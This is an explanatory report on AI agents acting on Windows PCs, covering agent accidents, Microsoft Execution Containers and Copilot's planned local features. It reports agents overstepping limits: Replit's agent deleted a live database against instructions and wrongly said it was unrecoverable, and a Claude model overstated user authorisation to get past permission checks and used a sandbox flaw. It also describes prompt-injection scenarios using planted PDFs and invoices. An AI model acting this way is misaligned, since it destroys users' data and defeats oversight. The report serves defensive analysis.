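No attacker was involved in the best-known accidents. The clearest confirmed case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a cloud service for building software. Jason Lemkin, an investor, had told Replit's agent not to make any more changes. The agent then deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate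 test databases from live ones.

Other cases rest mainly on one user's account. Two of them happened on Windows:

- In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By Gupta's account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows then gave each file the name of the missing folder, so every file overwrote the previous one. Gupta could not find the lost files.
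- In late 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, asked it to clear a project's cache, which holds temporary files. The user reported that it wiped the whole D: drive and bypassed the Recycle Bin, and that recovery software could not restore the photos and videos. Google said it was investigating.

In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov reported a similar accident with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on a family computer. He had asked the agent to organise the desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. It deleted years of family photos, which he recovered from Apple's cloud storage.

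The reports from individual users are plausible, and some came with screenshots or logs, but outsiders cannot easily check what the user typed or which permissions the agent had. The reports also don't show how often such accidents happen, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about folders that an agent tidied correctly.

In all four cases, the user had asked for something ordinary or had told the agent to stop making changes, and the agent had permission to do far more than the task required. The loss was permanent only if no copy existed elsewhere. The Recycle Bin is a poor substitute for a backup because files that an agent deletes with a typed command normally skip it.

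Agents can also surprise their users without destroying anything. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find the cause of a stray scrollbar and leaving the room. When Willison returned, it had opened windows in two browsers without being told to use one. This was one user's experience and did no harm, but an agent that took similar initiative to free space on a full disk could delete files the user wanted to keep.

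While monitoring internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic found the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model use a sandbox flaw to read files that were supposed to be out of reach, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that this later model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse.

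### Applying the results to Copilot on Windows

None of the attack rates above was measured on Copilot in Windows. Liao and colleagues used Ubuntu, and Anthropic tested its own models in its own software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, recommends that claims about an agent's security include the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the agent's permissions and the exact trust boundary. Changing any of these can change the result. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test, according to VentureBeat, but attackers given 200 attempts in a desktop test succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

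About half of attacks worked in the hardest tests and almost none did in Anthropic's desktop test, so neither result reliably predicts how often attacks on Copilot will work. That depends on the models Microsoft uses and the limits it places around them. The tests do show that an agent with access to files can follow a stranger's instructions to delete or send them, and that the best current models do so much less often than those of 2025.

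Copilot's new features are meant for files already on the PC, but most of the attacks came from elsewhere. In RedTeamCUA, the malicious text was on a website. VentureBeat describes a case more like Copilot's, in which a file planted on the user's computer made Claude Cowork leak data.

A direct test of Copilot would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could put a PDF with hidden instructions in the Downloads folder of a Copilot+ PC, ask Copilot to sort the folder, and see whether it deletes a dummy tax return in Documents or sends it elsewhere. They would need to repeat the test with each permission setting and with attackers who can rewrite the PDF after each failed attempt. They would also need to check that Copilot still sorts harmless files, since an assistant that refused every task would also pass the security test.

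## Microsoft Execution Containers and the limits they place on agents

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a system that restricts what an agent can reach, to limit the damage from planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes. Microsoft introduced it as an early preview at Build, its developer conference, on 2 June 2026. It made MXC generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October, the day it announced the new Copilot features.

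MXC is a free, open-source library that developers build into their own software, so most people will use it without seeing it. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command-line window, had adopted it by June, according to Microsoft. The chip maker Nvidia built its agent software, OpenShell, on MXC. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in MXC's success, said at Microsoft's October event that agents would be a "nonstarter" without it (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*).

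*Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the general release, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent has to edit the site's files, and it may need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site works. It might also change that configuration to finish faster, which could break the site. With MXC, the developer can let the agent edit the site's files but only read the configuration. Windows should then refuse the change, whether it results from a planted instruction, a faulty plugin or the model's own mistake.

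### From a policy to a running program

The developer first writes a policy that lists the folders a program may read and those it may also change. The policy also sets whether the program can use the network, use the clipboard or open windows on the screen. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code of the June preview and found that, unless the developer allowed them, a program got no network connection, no clipboard and no way to send fake key presses to other programs.

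MXC then chooses an isolation method. In the June code, the developer could name one in the request. Otherwise, MXC used a restricted process. It used the strongest version of that method that the PC supported.

Next, MXC translates the policy into restrictions that Windows can enforce. For a restricted process, Windows creates the program in a suspended state, and MXC attaches the remaining limits before the program starts, so it never runs without them. The program also gets a fresh set of environment variables, which are settings that a program normally inherits from whatever started it. Developers often keep passwords for online services in these variables.

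While the program runs, Windows checks each attempt to open a file, much as it does when one user tries to open another's documents. The policy is stored where the program cannot change it, so an agent cannot give itself more access. When the program finishes, MXC passes its output back to the software that started it.

That software may itself be outside the container. Developers can use MXC to confine a single piece of code the model has written, a plugin, or the entire agent, so products described as running in MXC can have very different protection.

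### How the isolation methods work

Process isolation is the quickest method. It runs the program in the user's own session but with a much weaker access token. On Windows it is based on AppContainer, an existing type of restricted process that starts with almost no access and is granted each right separately. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which may run hundreds of short commands and would become annoying to use if each command took several seconds to start.

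Windows has a new function that can set up all these restrictions in one step. On PCs without it, the standard June version of MXC added an entry for the container to the access control lists of the user's real files and removed it afterwards. MXC recorded these changes so that it could undo them the next time it started after a crash.

Session isolation runs the agent under a separate Windows account, as the agent workspace did for Copilot Actions, so the agent cannot read the user's clipboard or type into the user's windows. In a full run, MXC creates the account, shares the permitted folders with it, runs the program and deletes the account. This avoids a weakness of Copilot Actions, whose accounts kept their folder access between tasks. However, Microsoft said the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, which would not suit an agent that clicks through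 apps.

Holmwood found a warning about session isolation in the June code. If a developer asked to share a top-level folder, such as the whole C: drive, Windows gave the agent access to everything inside it. Microsoft's programmers had added an "emergency mitigation" that ignored requests to share drives, the Windows folder and a few others. They noted that a developer could still get around it, for example with a link to one of those folders, and that the proper fix belonged in Windows itself. The flaw would matter mainly when a developer asked for too much access, since an agent cannot normally write its own policy.

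Programs in a restricted process or a separate session still use the same Windows kernel as everything else on the PC, so a flaw in the kernel could let them escape those limits. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an attacker inside one would also have to get past the hypervisor that runs it.

MXC can use Windows Sandbox, which starts a complete temporary copy of Windows. The June version reused the same copy for several runs, so changes made by one program could affect the next. MXC can also start a micro-VM, which contains only what a piece of code needs to run. One type, NanVix, takes about 100 milliseconds to start and uses about 100 megabytes of memory, according to Microsoft's documentation as summarised in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of public notes on the project.

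NanVix copies the permitted files into the virtual machine rather than opening the user's folders directly, and it copies the writable ones back when the program ends. If the machine crashes or the program runs out of time, the original files stay unchanged. But NanVix also copies files back when a program ends normally and reports an error, so a half-finished edit can replace a good file.

MXC can also run programs in Linux containers through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which is useful for agents that rely on Linux tools.

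### What one policy stops

Suppose a user called Ana wants an agent to add up the receipts in one folder and save a summary in another. The agent writes a short program to do this, and its developer runs the program in MXC. In the format of the June preview, the main part of the policy would look like this:

```
filesystem: {
  readonlyPaths:  ["C:\\Users\\Ana\\Documents\\Receipts"],
  readwritePaths: ["C:\\Users\\Ana\\Documents\\Tax 2026"]
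},
network: { allowOutbound: false },
timeoutMs: 30000
```

The last line stops the program after 30 seconds. A real policy would be slightly longer, because the program also has to read its own components and may need a folder for temporary files. MXC includes functions that add these locations automatically.

One of the receipts, a PDF from a stranger, contains hidden instructions. The model reads the PDF, follows them, and writes a malicious program instead of the one Ana needs.

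| What the program tries to do | Result if MXC works as designed |
|---|---|
| Read Ana's medical letters in another folder | Windows refuses |
| Read SSH keys or browser cookies | Windows refuses |
| Delete or change the receipts | Windows refuses, because the folder is read-only |
| Upload a receipt to the attacker's website | Windows refuses the connection |
| Save a false total in the Tax 2026 folder | Succeeds |
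| Delete last year's summary from the Tax 2026 folder | Succeeds |
| Save a document with new hidden instructions there | Succeeds, and another agent might read it later |
| Return the text of the receipts as its output | Succeeds |

The policy removes the most serious risks, because the program cannot reach most of Ana's files or contact the attacker. But it cannot block false totals while allowing correct ones, because both are changes to a file that the program is allowed to write. Ana could restore the deleted summary if she had a backup of the Tax 2026 folder. A false total is harder to notice, and she might send it to the tax office. The developer could reduce the damage by giving the program an empty folder for its results, so that it has nothing to overwrite.

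The output in the last row of the table goes to the rest of the agent, which is outside the container in this example and may have a network connection. If the agent uses a model in the cloud, it sends the output to that model's provider as part of the next request. A planted instruction could also make the agent put the output into a web search or an email. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict the agent's other tools or put the whole agent in a container. A fully contained agent would need some network access to use a cloud model, but could run without it if the model were on the PC.

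Many useful tasks also require a connection to at least one service. If Ana wants the summary saved to her online storage, the policy has to allow the storage provider's address. If the attacker has an account with the same provider, a malicious program could upload the receipts to that account, and the network rule would permit it because the address is on the list. EchoLeak similarly sent data through a Microsoft service that Copilot's rules allowed.

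CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) explains that a sandbox on the PC cannot control what a signed-in account does on a remote service. If an agent has a user's full login for an email service, MXC can block or allow the connection, but it cannot let the agent read messages while preventing it from deleting them. The service has to provide that limit, for instance through a separate login with fewer rights. CodeReport Global advises developers not to pass their own passwords and keys to code that a model has written.

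How much protection MXC provides depends on the policy the developer sets. A demonstration in *Sabbour.Mxc.Sdk 0.1.2*, on the software library site NuGet, uses MXC to run the same command under two policies. The command tries to contact a website and read a private SSH key. The first policy allows network access and makes the key's folder readable, so the command does both. The second blocks the network and exposes only a working folder. Running an agent in a container therefore provides no meaningful protection if the developer's policy allows too much.

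### From the June preview to the October release

In June, Microsoft warned developers on the introductory page (README) of the project's public code repository that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It also said that some policies its tools generated were "overly permissive", so a developer who asked for narrow limits might have got wider ones.

Some features were missing on Windows. Developers could not block a folder inside one they had allowed, so they could not, for instance, let an agent read Documents except for a folder of medical letters. The README also listed blocking outgoing connections and filtering them by site as not yet supported on Windows, so Ana's policy would not have been reliable in June. Holmwood did find code for both in the repository, so Microsoft had apparently begun the work but did not want developers to depend on it.

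Microsoft called process isolation "stable" even while this warning applied. "Stable" here meant that developers could use the method without turning on experimental features, not that it was secure.

| Method on Windows | June 2026 preview | After 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Stable; the default | Stable; the default, supported from Windows 11 version 24H2 |
| Session isolation | Experimental; needed a test version of Windows | On Microsoft's list of methods; status unclear |
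| Windows Sandbox | Experimental | Still offered; status unclear |
| Micro-VMs | Experimental | Experimental |
| Linux containers through WSL | Experimental | On Microsoft's list of methods; status unclear |

It is unclear whether session isolation and Linux containers are experimental, because the accounts differ slightly. In CodeReport Global's summary of Microsoft's October overview, only micro-VMs are clearly labeled "experimental". But *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* notes that no isolation method changed when Microsoft dropped its warning. The technology behind the Linux containers was unreleased in June, and Pogorelec (2026), in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*, reported its general release at the end of September.

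Accounts from June also differ on micro-VMs. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes them as planned, as Microsoft did in its announcement, but Holmwood had already found two kinds in the code. Both accounts can be right, because a company may publish code long before it is ready to support it.

Microsoft removed the security warning from the README on 6 October, the day before the general release. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, version 1.0 of the developer tools supports three programming languages instead of one, and Microsoft has promised that later 1.x versions will not break developers' existing code. On Windows, MXC can now block access to a folder inside an allowed one. Version 1.0 also lets developers block all outgoing connections, although CodeReport Global recommends checking that the rule works with the chosen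 isolation method. A patch followed on 17 October.

Ana's policy was therefore much more realistic in October than in June, but Microsoft's current security promises are less clear. General availability means that Microsoft considers a product ready for normal use and will support it. Removing a warning does not by itself commit Microsoft to treating every escape from a container as a vulnerability. In the October announcement, Microsoft wrote that a container "is designed to prevent" forbidden operations, which describes an aim. The distinction mattered in the dispute over Recall, where Microsoft declined to treat Hagenah's attack as a vulnerability because it crossed no official boundary.

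The notes recommend treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a barrier to a determined attacker. This seems sensible for process isolation until Microsoft makes a clearer commitment or independent researchers have tried hard to break it. MXC still gives some protection against attackers. If the container works, a planted instruction that tells an agent to open a forbidden file will fail. To succeed, the attacker would have to get the agent to exploit a flaw in the container, which is much harder.

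Programmers debated the quality of MXC on the forum Hacker News on 9 October. One had "approximately zero confidence" in it because the documentation read as if someone had told an AI model to make things work at any cost. Another counted about 350,000 lines of code, and a third replied that at least half were comments or tests. A fourth claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. These comments are weak evidence that MXC is insecure. A large amount of new code leaves more room for mistakes, but MXC relies on older parts of Windows, such as AppContainer and the firewall, for much of its enforcement.

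Willison joined the discussion and pointed out that the same policy can provide different protection on different computers, because MXC's isolation methods can't all enforce the same limits. On a Mac, for example, MXC could not limit a program to particular websites. Microsoft also does not promise that MXC will behave correctly on versions of Windows 11 older than 24H2. CodeReport Global advises developers to make their software refuse to run if the isolation it needs is unavailable. An agent that continued without it would have the access MXC was supposed to remove.

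### Identity, records and central management

Session isolation, like the agent workspace, gives the agent a separate account so that Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's. The agent's identity can be local to the PC or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. An agent in the user's own session has no separate account, but Windows can tag its processes and access tokens, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*.

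A separate record of the agent's actions would have helped in the accidents with deleted files, where outsiders could not establish exactly what the agent had done. But the record would not show why the agent opened a tax return. The entry would be the same whether Ana had asked for the file or the agent had followed instructions in a stranger's PDF.

The records also raise a privacy concern, because a list of the files an agent has opened can reveal a lot about its user. According to the project's notes, MXC sends usage data to Microsoft only if the developer turns this on, the Windows user consents and any administrator's policy allows it.

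Organisations are supposed to control this through Intune, which manages the settings of their PCs, and Agent 365, which keeps track of their AI agents. An administrator could see which agents employees are running, require those agents to use MXC, and choose which folders they may open. An insurance company, for example, could keep every coding agent away from its customer files, whatever each developer had chosen.

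When Microsoft released MXC in October, developers could use it in finished products, but administrators did not yet have the promised tools for managing it. Windows Mode's *Build 2026* had reported that MXC would work with Agent 365 in July, and Microsoft's June announcement described the connection in the present tense. At the October release, however, Microsoft wrote that Agent 365's controls for agents on PCs, and the use of Entra to tell agents from people, would come "soon". Millward reported on 9 October that the Intune policies for process isolation were also still to come. Pogorelec reports that Intune could already turn off Linux containers or restrict where their software comes from.

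Organisations can also keep an agent off employees' PCs. Windows 365 for Agents, which was generally available by June, gives the agent a separate PC in Microsoft's cloud. If the agent causes damage, the organisation can delete that machine and start again. This is of little use to someone who wants help with files on their own laptop, since they would first have to copy the files to the cloud.

### Who sets the policy on a home PC

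Microsoft wrote in October that an agent must run within a boundary "defined by the developer or organization". A home PC isn't managed by an organisation, so the developer sets the boundary. Copilot's developer is Microsoft, which also makes the sandbox and Windows.

Leaving most of the policy to developers is reasonable because they know which components their program needs, and few home users could write a correct list of folders and network addresses. Good limits also protect users without asking for their approval, which matters because users approve many dangerous requests.

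But developers have an incentive to give agents broad access, because customers complain when a policy is so strict that the agent fails. A policy that is too broad causes no visible problems until something goes wrong, and then the customer loses the files. A home user is also unlikely to know that the policy exists, let alone whether it covers one folder or all of Documents.

MXC's audit mode could help developers write narrower policies. It records which files a trusted program opens and creates a policy from that record. This works best for a program that does the same thing every time. An agent may need the Pictures folder for one task and Downloads for the next, so a recording of the first task would not cover the second. Audit mode also turns the sandbox off while recording, which makes it dangerous to use with code that a model has just written.

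A developer could let the user set the part of the policy that matters most to them. When Ana asks for a summary of her receipts, the agent could open the usual folder picker and put only the folder she chooses in the policy. She would not have to understand MXC, and her choice would apply only to that task. One programmer on Hacker News suggested instead that an agent start with very little access and keep working when Windows blocks something. The user could later review the blocked attempts and allow some of them. This would interrupt the user less, but they would still have to recognise a suspicious request.

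These limits don't apply to an agent whose developer has not used MXC. A company will be able to require MXC through Intune, but home users have no way to require it for every agent they install. A technically skilled user can start a command-line agent through MXC's separate program and write the policy for it. Other people have to rely on the developer or on Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus software, which Microsoft says can detect prompt injection on consumer PCs too. Defender can stop only attacks it recognises, whereas a container can block access to a file even when an attack goes undetected.

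## What Microsoft announced for Copilot in October 2026

Microsoft released MXC for general use on 7 October 2026, but the features it announced that day for the Copilot app on Copilot+ PCs were not yet available. With "local context", Copilot will read files and recent activity on a PC. "Local actions" will let it carry out tasks there, and "local models" will do some of the AI work without the cloud. Microsoft also uses the name "hybrid intelligence" for changes to GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, but those changes have a different timetable.

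### Files and recent activity

In Chen's example, a user with a half-written report on the PC can ask Copilot about it without pasting the text into the chat.

Microsoft does not define "recent activity" in the summary that opens its announcement, and Chen does not explain it either. Nová writes in *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* that recent activity will give Copilot more context for its answers.

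The narrowest possibility is a list of recently opened files. The Copilot app that Microsoft (2025) described took such a list from Windows and showed only files of a type it could read. In September 2026, Microsoft used the same phrase more broadly when it wrote that people could "review recent activity" on the Copilot app's new home screen as their work moved between meetings, chats, documents and emails. The broadest possibility is everything that has appeared on the screen, which is what Recall records. Neither Microsoft's summary nor Chen mentions Recall. Copilot would not need it to find a draft report, because a list of recent files would be enough.

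A list of file names can reveal that someone is working on a divorce settlement. Months of screenshots could also reveal the terms and what the person told their friends about them.

It is also unclear where the activity data would be stored and for how long. If Copilot reads the list of recent files that Windows already keeps, it creates no new record to protect. A new log of what the user does in each app would give malware something else to steal, as Recall's first database did. A thief would learn much more from a log covering three months than from one covering a day.

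### Tasks on the PC

According to Chen, Copilot will be able to organise files, run diagnostics, troubleshoot faults and write code on the device. Nová adds that it will be able to change system settings.

Microsoft already had a similar feature. Its *Use the Copilot on Windows app to get PC insights* explains how Copilot can retrieve information to answer questions about the PC, such as whether the antivirus software is running or how healthy the battery is. With local actions, Copilot could also try to fix the problems it finds.

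Letting an assistant fix a fault is riskier than letting it only describe the fault. Suppose antivirus software has blocked a downloaded program, and the user complains that the program won't start. An assistant that can only read would report the block, but one that can change settings might turn the protection off, particularly if the program's instructions, written by a stranger, recommend it. Windows normally requires an administrator's approval for changes like this, so the risk depends largely on which account Copilot acts under and whether the user approves. Microsoft's summary does not list which settings Copilot may change.

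Users will be able to type simple commands such as "switch to dark mode" or "turn on Bluetooth" in the taskbar, and Windows Search will carry them out instead of showing a list of links. Chen reports that Search handles thousands of such commands, but that Microsoft has not explained what happens when it misreads one. The risk of prompt injection is low if Search acts only on what the user types, because the input then doesn't include a stranger's document. Mistakes are also easy to reverse when the command only changes a colour scheme.

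### Models on the PC

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. A PC has to hold these in memory to run the model, so developers shrink models by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. Millward reports that Microsoft shrinks its coding model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, by about 80 per cent by using 3 bits per parameter. That figure makes sense if the original uses 16 bits, a common format, because 3 is about 19 per cent of 16.

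The shrunken model can still process up to 256,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 190,000 English words. A version of Nvidia's Nemotron model with more than 70 billion parameters needs just over 20 GB of memory at 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 140 GB at 16 bits.

These models are meant for new PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, such as Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, which starts at $2,599 and is advertised with 128 GB of memory. Most Copilot+ PCs are less powerful. When Microsoft introduced the category in 2024, it required only 16 GB, which is too little for even the shrunken Nemotron. An ordinary Copilot+ PC would have to use a smaller model or send more of the work to the cloud. A question about a tax return that stays on an expensive laptop might therefore be sent to the cloud from a cheaper one.

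Chen writes that Copilot will handle simpler tasks on the PC and send heavier ones to the cloud. The two reasons Nová gives for using local models are lower cloud costs and more user control over data. The summary of Microsoft's announcement, reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, emphasizes cost more, with a promise that local models will help "your tokens go further". This matters to customers who pay by the amount of text that cloud models process.

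Saving money and protecting privacy can require different decisions about which requests Copilot sends to the cloud. Turning off Bluetooth is easy and reveals nothing, while comparing two medical reports is difficult and very private. If Copilot decides by difficulty, it is more likely to send the medical reports.

*Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026) describes HydraFusion, a system that picks one or more models for each task while balancing performance, cost and speed. Privacy is not one of those factors. GitHub Copilot will choose between the PC and the cloud "behind the scenes", so that programmers don't have to. That is convenient, but a programmer who has promised to keep a client's code on the PC would need to know where the code went and be able to stop it from leaving. Microsoft does not explain in the summary whether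 the Copilot app will choose in the same way, or whether users can tell it to keep a file on the PC.

### Home, Code and Autopilot

The new features will be part of the redesigned Copilot app that Microsoft had announced two weeks earlier, on 25 September. The app has three modes, according to *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, a repost of Microsoft's announcement.

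Home, the starting screen, has two ways of working. Chat answers questions and helps with drafts, one message at a time. Cowork takes on a whole job, such as preparing a briefing about a customer, and returns the finished result. Home also includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

Code lets people build software by describing it, and it uses the same technology as GitHub Copilot. Chen reports that Code will be able to make a Windows app from a single prompt.

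Autopilot is a personal agent that, in Microsoft's words, "keeps working even when you're not". *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as always on and reports that Microsoft charges for it by usage.

The new app replaces the separate consumer and workplace versions of Copilot, according to *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026). This makes it harder to tell which protections apply, because two people could use the same app under different terms, one with a personal account and the other with an employer's.

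Microsoft also plans to let Copilot choose between Chat, Cowork and Code, so that users only have to describe what they need. Someone who thinks they are asking a question could then start an agent that creates or changes files. This would be much safer if permission prompts depended on the action Copilot was about to take, whichever mode it had chosen.

### Autopilot with access to the PC

Chen reports that the October plan gives Autopilot local context and the ability to act on the device. This is probably the riskiest part of the announcement, because Autopilot may open a file hours after the user last touched the PC, whereas a person using Chat has just asked for something and is usually looking at the screen. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that agents can run around the clock, "often without someone watching every step".

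Suppose a user tells Autopilot to keep the Downloads folder tidy. Overnight, a supplier's invoice with hidden instructions arrives by email, and another program saves it there. Autopilot opens the invoice to decide where it belongs while the user is asleep and can't intervene. In Copilot Actions, the user could at least have watched the agent and stopped it, though few people would have watched for long.

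Asking the user for approval would not work well at that hour either. Autopilot could wait until morning, which is safer but removes much of the benefit of running overnight. Or it could rely on permission the user gave earlier, which would leave the container and network rules as the main protection. Microsoft does not explain in its summary which Autopilot will do.

Microsoft charges for Autopilot by usage, so a planted instruction to keep repeating a task could cost the user money even if no data left the PC. Running the model locally would reduce that cost.

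Few people could have tested this combination before the announcement. Autopilot was due to enter a private preview at the end of September, and only customers Microsoft selects can join.

### What happens to one request

A sales manager with three drafts of a quarterly report saved on their PC might ask Copilot to combine them into a final version. The manager would first have to give Copilot permission to use local context. Software on the PC would then look for the drafts, perhaps starting with recently opened files.

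Copilot may open more than the three drafts, because a file name doesn't always show whether a document is relevant. It might also read a spreadsheet of sales figures or a letter from a customer who has complained. Up to this point, all of this text could stay on the PC.

A local model could then do the easier work, such as identifying the latest draft or listing the differences between drafts. Writing a coherent report from conflicting drafts is harder, and Copilot might send that part to a cloud model, which would require sending text from the drafts as well as the request. The local model could extract the important passages first to limit what Copilot sends. Microsoft does not say in the summary whether it will, or whether Copilot will warn the manager before any text leaves the PC.

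Once the text reaches Microsoft's servers, the manager's privacy depends on Microsoft's terms. The company's existing privacy FAQ for Copilot gives some idea of those terms. In it, Microsoft says that it does not train on images people share through Copilot Vision, a feature that can view the screen, or keep them after the session ends. It may keep a transcript of the conversation to help detect abuse and to let the user return to the conversation later. The user can delete the transcript.

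If Microsoft applied a similar rule to local files and deleted the drafts immediately, Copilot's answer might still quote them at length, and that answer would be in the transcript. The FAQ also predates the October announcement, and its rule for images does not establish what will happen to files that Copilot finds by itself. Different terms apply if the manager uses an employer's account. Microsoft has promised Microsoft 365 Copilot customers that it does not train its foundation models on their prompts and documents.

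The finished report could also expose information, because Copilot can now create Word documents that are "live for your whole team" as soon as it writes them. If Copilot included a colleague's salary from an early draft on the manager's PC, the whole team might see it, even without an attacker or a software flaw. The manager could prevent this by having Copilot write to a private file first.

### Which features run inside MXC

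Chen reports that code Copilot generates, including the apps people build in Code, will run in MXC. Nikoletich and Schaefer write that GitHub Copilot can run commands with controlled access to files, networks and credentials. None of them says the same about Copilot reading a draft, moving a file or changing a setting, and neither does Microsoft in its summary. These statements are narrower than Chen's introduction, which describes the new features as governed by MXC and could give the impression that everything Copilot does on a PC will happen inside a container.

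Whether MXC can limit Copilot when it moves files depends on how Microsoft builds the feature. Copilot could sort a folder by writing a short program, which MXC would confine to that folder. If Copilot used a ready-made Windows function instead, there would be no generated code to contain, and the limits would have to come from something else, such as a separate account for Copilot.

It is also unclear whether the part of Copilot that searches for files runs inside the MXC container. If it runs outside, MXC would not stop it from reading a tax return.

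MXC can contain an app made in Code while Copilot builds and tests it, but the user will presumably want to keep using the app if it is useful. If it then runs as an ordinary program, it has the same access to the user's files as any other program. Most people who build an app by describing it in one sentence will not be able to check its code for mistakes.

### What users and administrators can control

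Microsoft promised that Copilot will use local context only with the user's permission. The summary lacks the details needed to judge how much control this gives people. Earlier Windows and Copilot features show which controls Microsoft has offered, but it may not use the same ones again.

| Control | What Microsoft announced for October's features | What earlier features offered |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Copilot needs the user's permission | PC insights asks before it reads any system or file data |
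| Scope | No list of folders in the summary | Six personal folders as one unit, for agents with their own account |
| Withdrawing permission | No details in the summary | A Settings page for each agent |
| Undoing an action | No details in the summary | Excel shows what Copilot changed and why |
| Administrator settings | MXC policies for files and networks; Intune controls "soon" | A switch to turn off the agent workspace or connectors |

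The rule for PC insights is stricter than the one for the agent workspace. Copilot works out what it needs to answer the question, asks for permission, and then retrieves "only the necessary data". If Microsoft applied this rule to local context, the sales manager could see that Copilot was requesting three drafts and a customer's letter, and refuse the letter. But a user who asked Copilot for help twenty times a day would see many permission prompts, and an agent that worked overnight could not use this method.

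The wording of a prompt can also make it harder to refuse. When Microsoft began asking for consent to open personal folders in December 2025, the pop-up offered "Not now" instead of "Never allow", according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025). The site expected Microsoft to change this. Users who knew where to look could still refuse permanently in Settings.

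Earlier test versions of the Copilot app had separate permissions for finding files and for reading them. That separation would be useful here, because someone who has only forgotten where they saved a contract could let Copilot find it without letting Copilot read it.

Withdrawing permission stops Copilot from opening more files, but text it has already sent to the cloud may remain in a transcript, and instructions may remain in its memory. The user would have to delete those separately.

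An undo function is the most important control for local actions. If Copilot moves 400 files into the wrong folders, the user needs a list of the moves and a way to reverse them together, because putting the files back one at a time could take hours.

Companies will have more control than home users, but Chen points out that MXC's protection depends on administrators writing the policies. If the Copilot features arrive before the promised Intune settings for MXC, a company might prefer to keep the features switched off.

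### What had shipped by early December

Many of the dates Microsoft gave in September and October were for the start of limited tests. Its Frontier programme, for example, gives customers early access to unfinished Copilot features.

| Feature | Announced in 2026 | Last confirmed state | What Microsoft planned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local context, actions and models in the Copilot app | 7 October | Announced | Release on Copilot+ PCs over the coming months |
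| Autopilot's access to the PC | 7 October | Announced | No date |
| Windows Search actions | 7 October | In testing by Windows Insiders from 7 October | General release in autumn |
| MXC on Windows 11 | 2 June | Shipped on 7 October | Intune settings "soon" |
| GitHub Copilot's choice between PC and cloud | 7 October | Announced | Experimental preview by the end of October |
| Home | 25 September | Announced | Frontier tests within weeks |
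| Code | 25 September | Announced | Frontier tests from about the end of September, then wider release |
| Autopilot | 25 September | Announced | Private preview from the end of September |
| PCs with the RTX Spark chip | 7 October | Open for pre-order | Deliveries from 16 October |

*Microsoft may have finally fixed Windows search* (Bonifacic, 2026) gives the date for Windows Search. Microsoft and *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) give the dates for Home, Code and Autopilot. For Code, Microsoft wrote that the Frontier tests would start "in the coming weeks", while Millward expected them by the end of September.

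Several of these planned dates had passed by December, but Microsoft may not have met them. Microsoft presented more Copilot features on 17 November at Ignite, its conference for business customers. The summary in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) lists Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code, but does not mention local files. It is unclear whether any testers had received the local features by early December.

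Chen reports that the features will arrive at different times depending on the device, country and type of chip. Microsoft tested Copilot Actions everywhere except the European Economic Area, so users there may have to wait longer this time too. The variety of chips will also complicate security testing, because a result from a laptop that runs a large model locally may not apply to one that sends the same request to the cloud.

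## How commentators, administrators and users reacted

In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft had not yet released Copilot's features for local files, so people were reacting to an announcement and a few demonstrations. Supporters liked the idea of AI models that run on the PC, and some praised Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Critics disliked the idea of Copilot in the file system, or wanted less AI in Windows altogether. Some of the hostility appeared only in headlines and social media replies, where people did not always give their reasons.

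### System administrators

*Microsoft insiste avec Copilot* claims in its headline that administrators were "seeing red" and that Copilot will be able to act "freely" in the file system and take control of Windows. Neither the headline nor the article's summary names an administrator or gives a reason for their anger. The claim about administrators could be based on a survey or on a handful of comments under another article, so it is weak evidence of how many objected.

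Before the October announcement, OSnews' *windows explorer likely to get copilot ai sidebar* discussed a Windows Latest report that Microsoft was testing Copilot inside File Explorer, the Windows program for browsing folders. OSnews complained that administrators who wanted an official, supported way to turn off Copilot were "getting punched in the face by Microsoft".

An official way to remove Copilot matters to administrators who manage thousands of PCs. They can delete the app with a script, but a Windows update might bring it back, and they might not notice until an employee has used Copilot on a client's documents.

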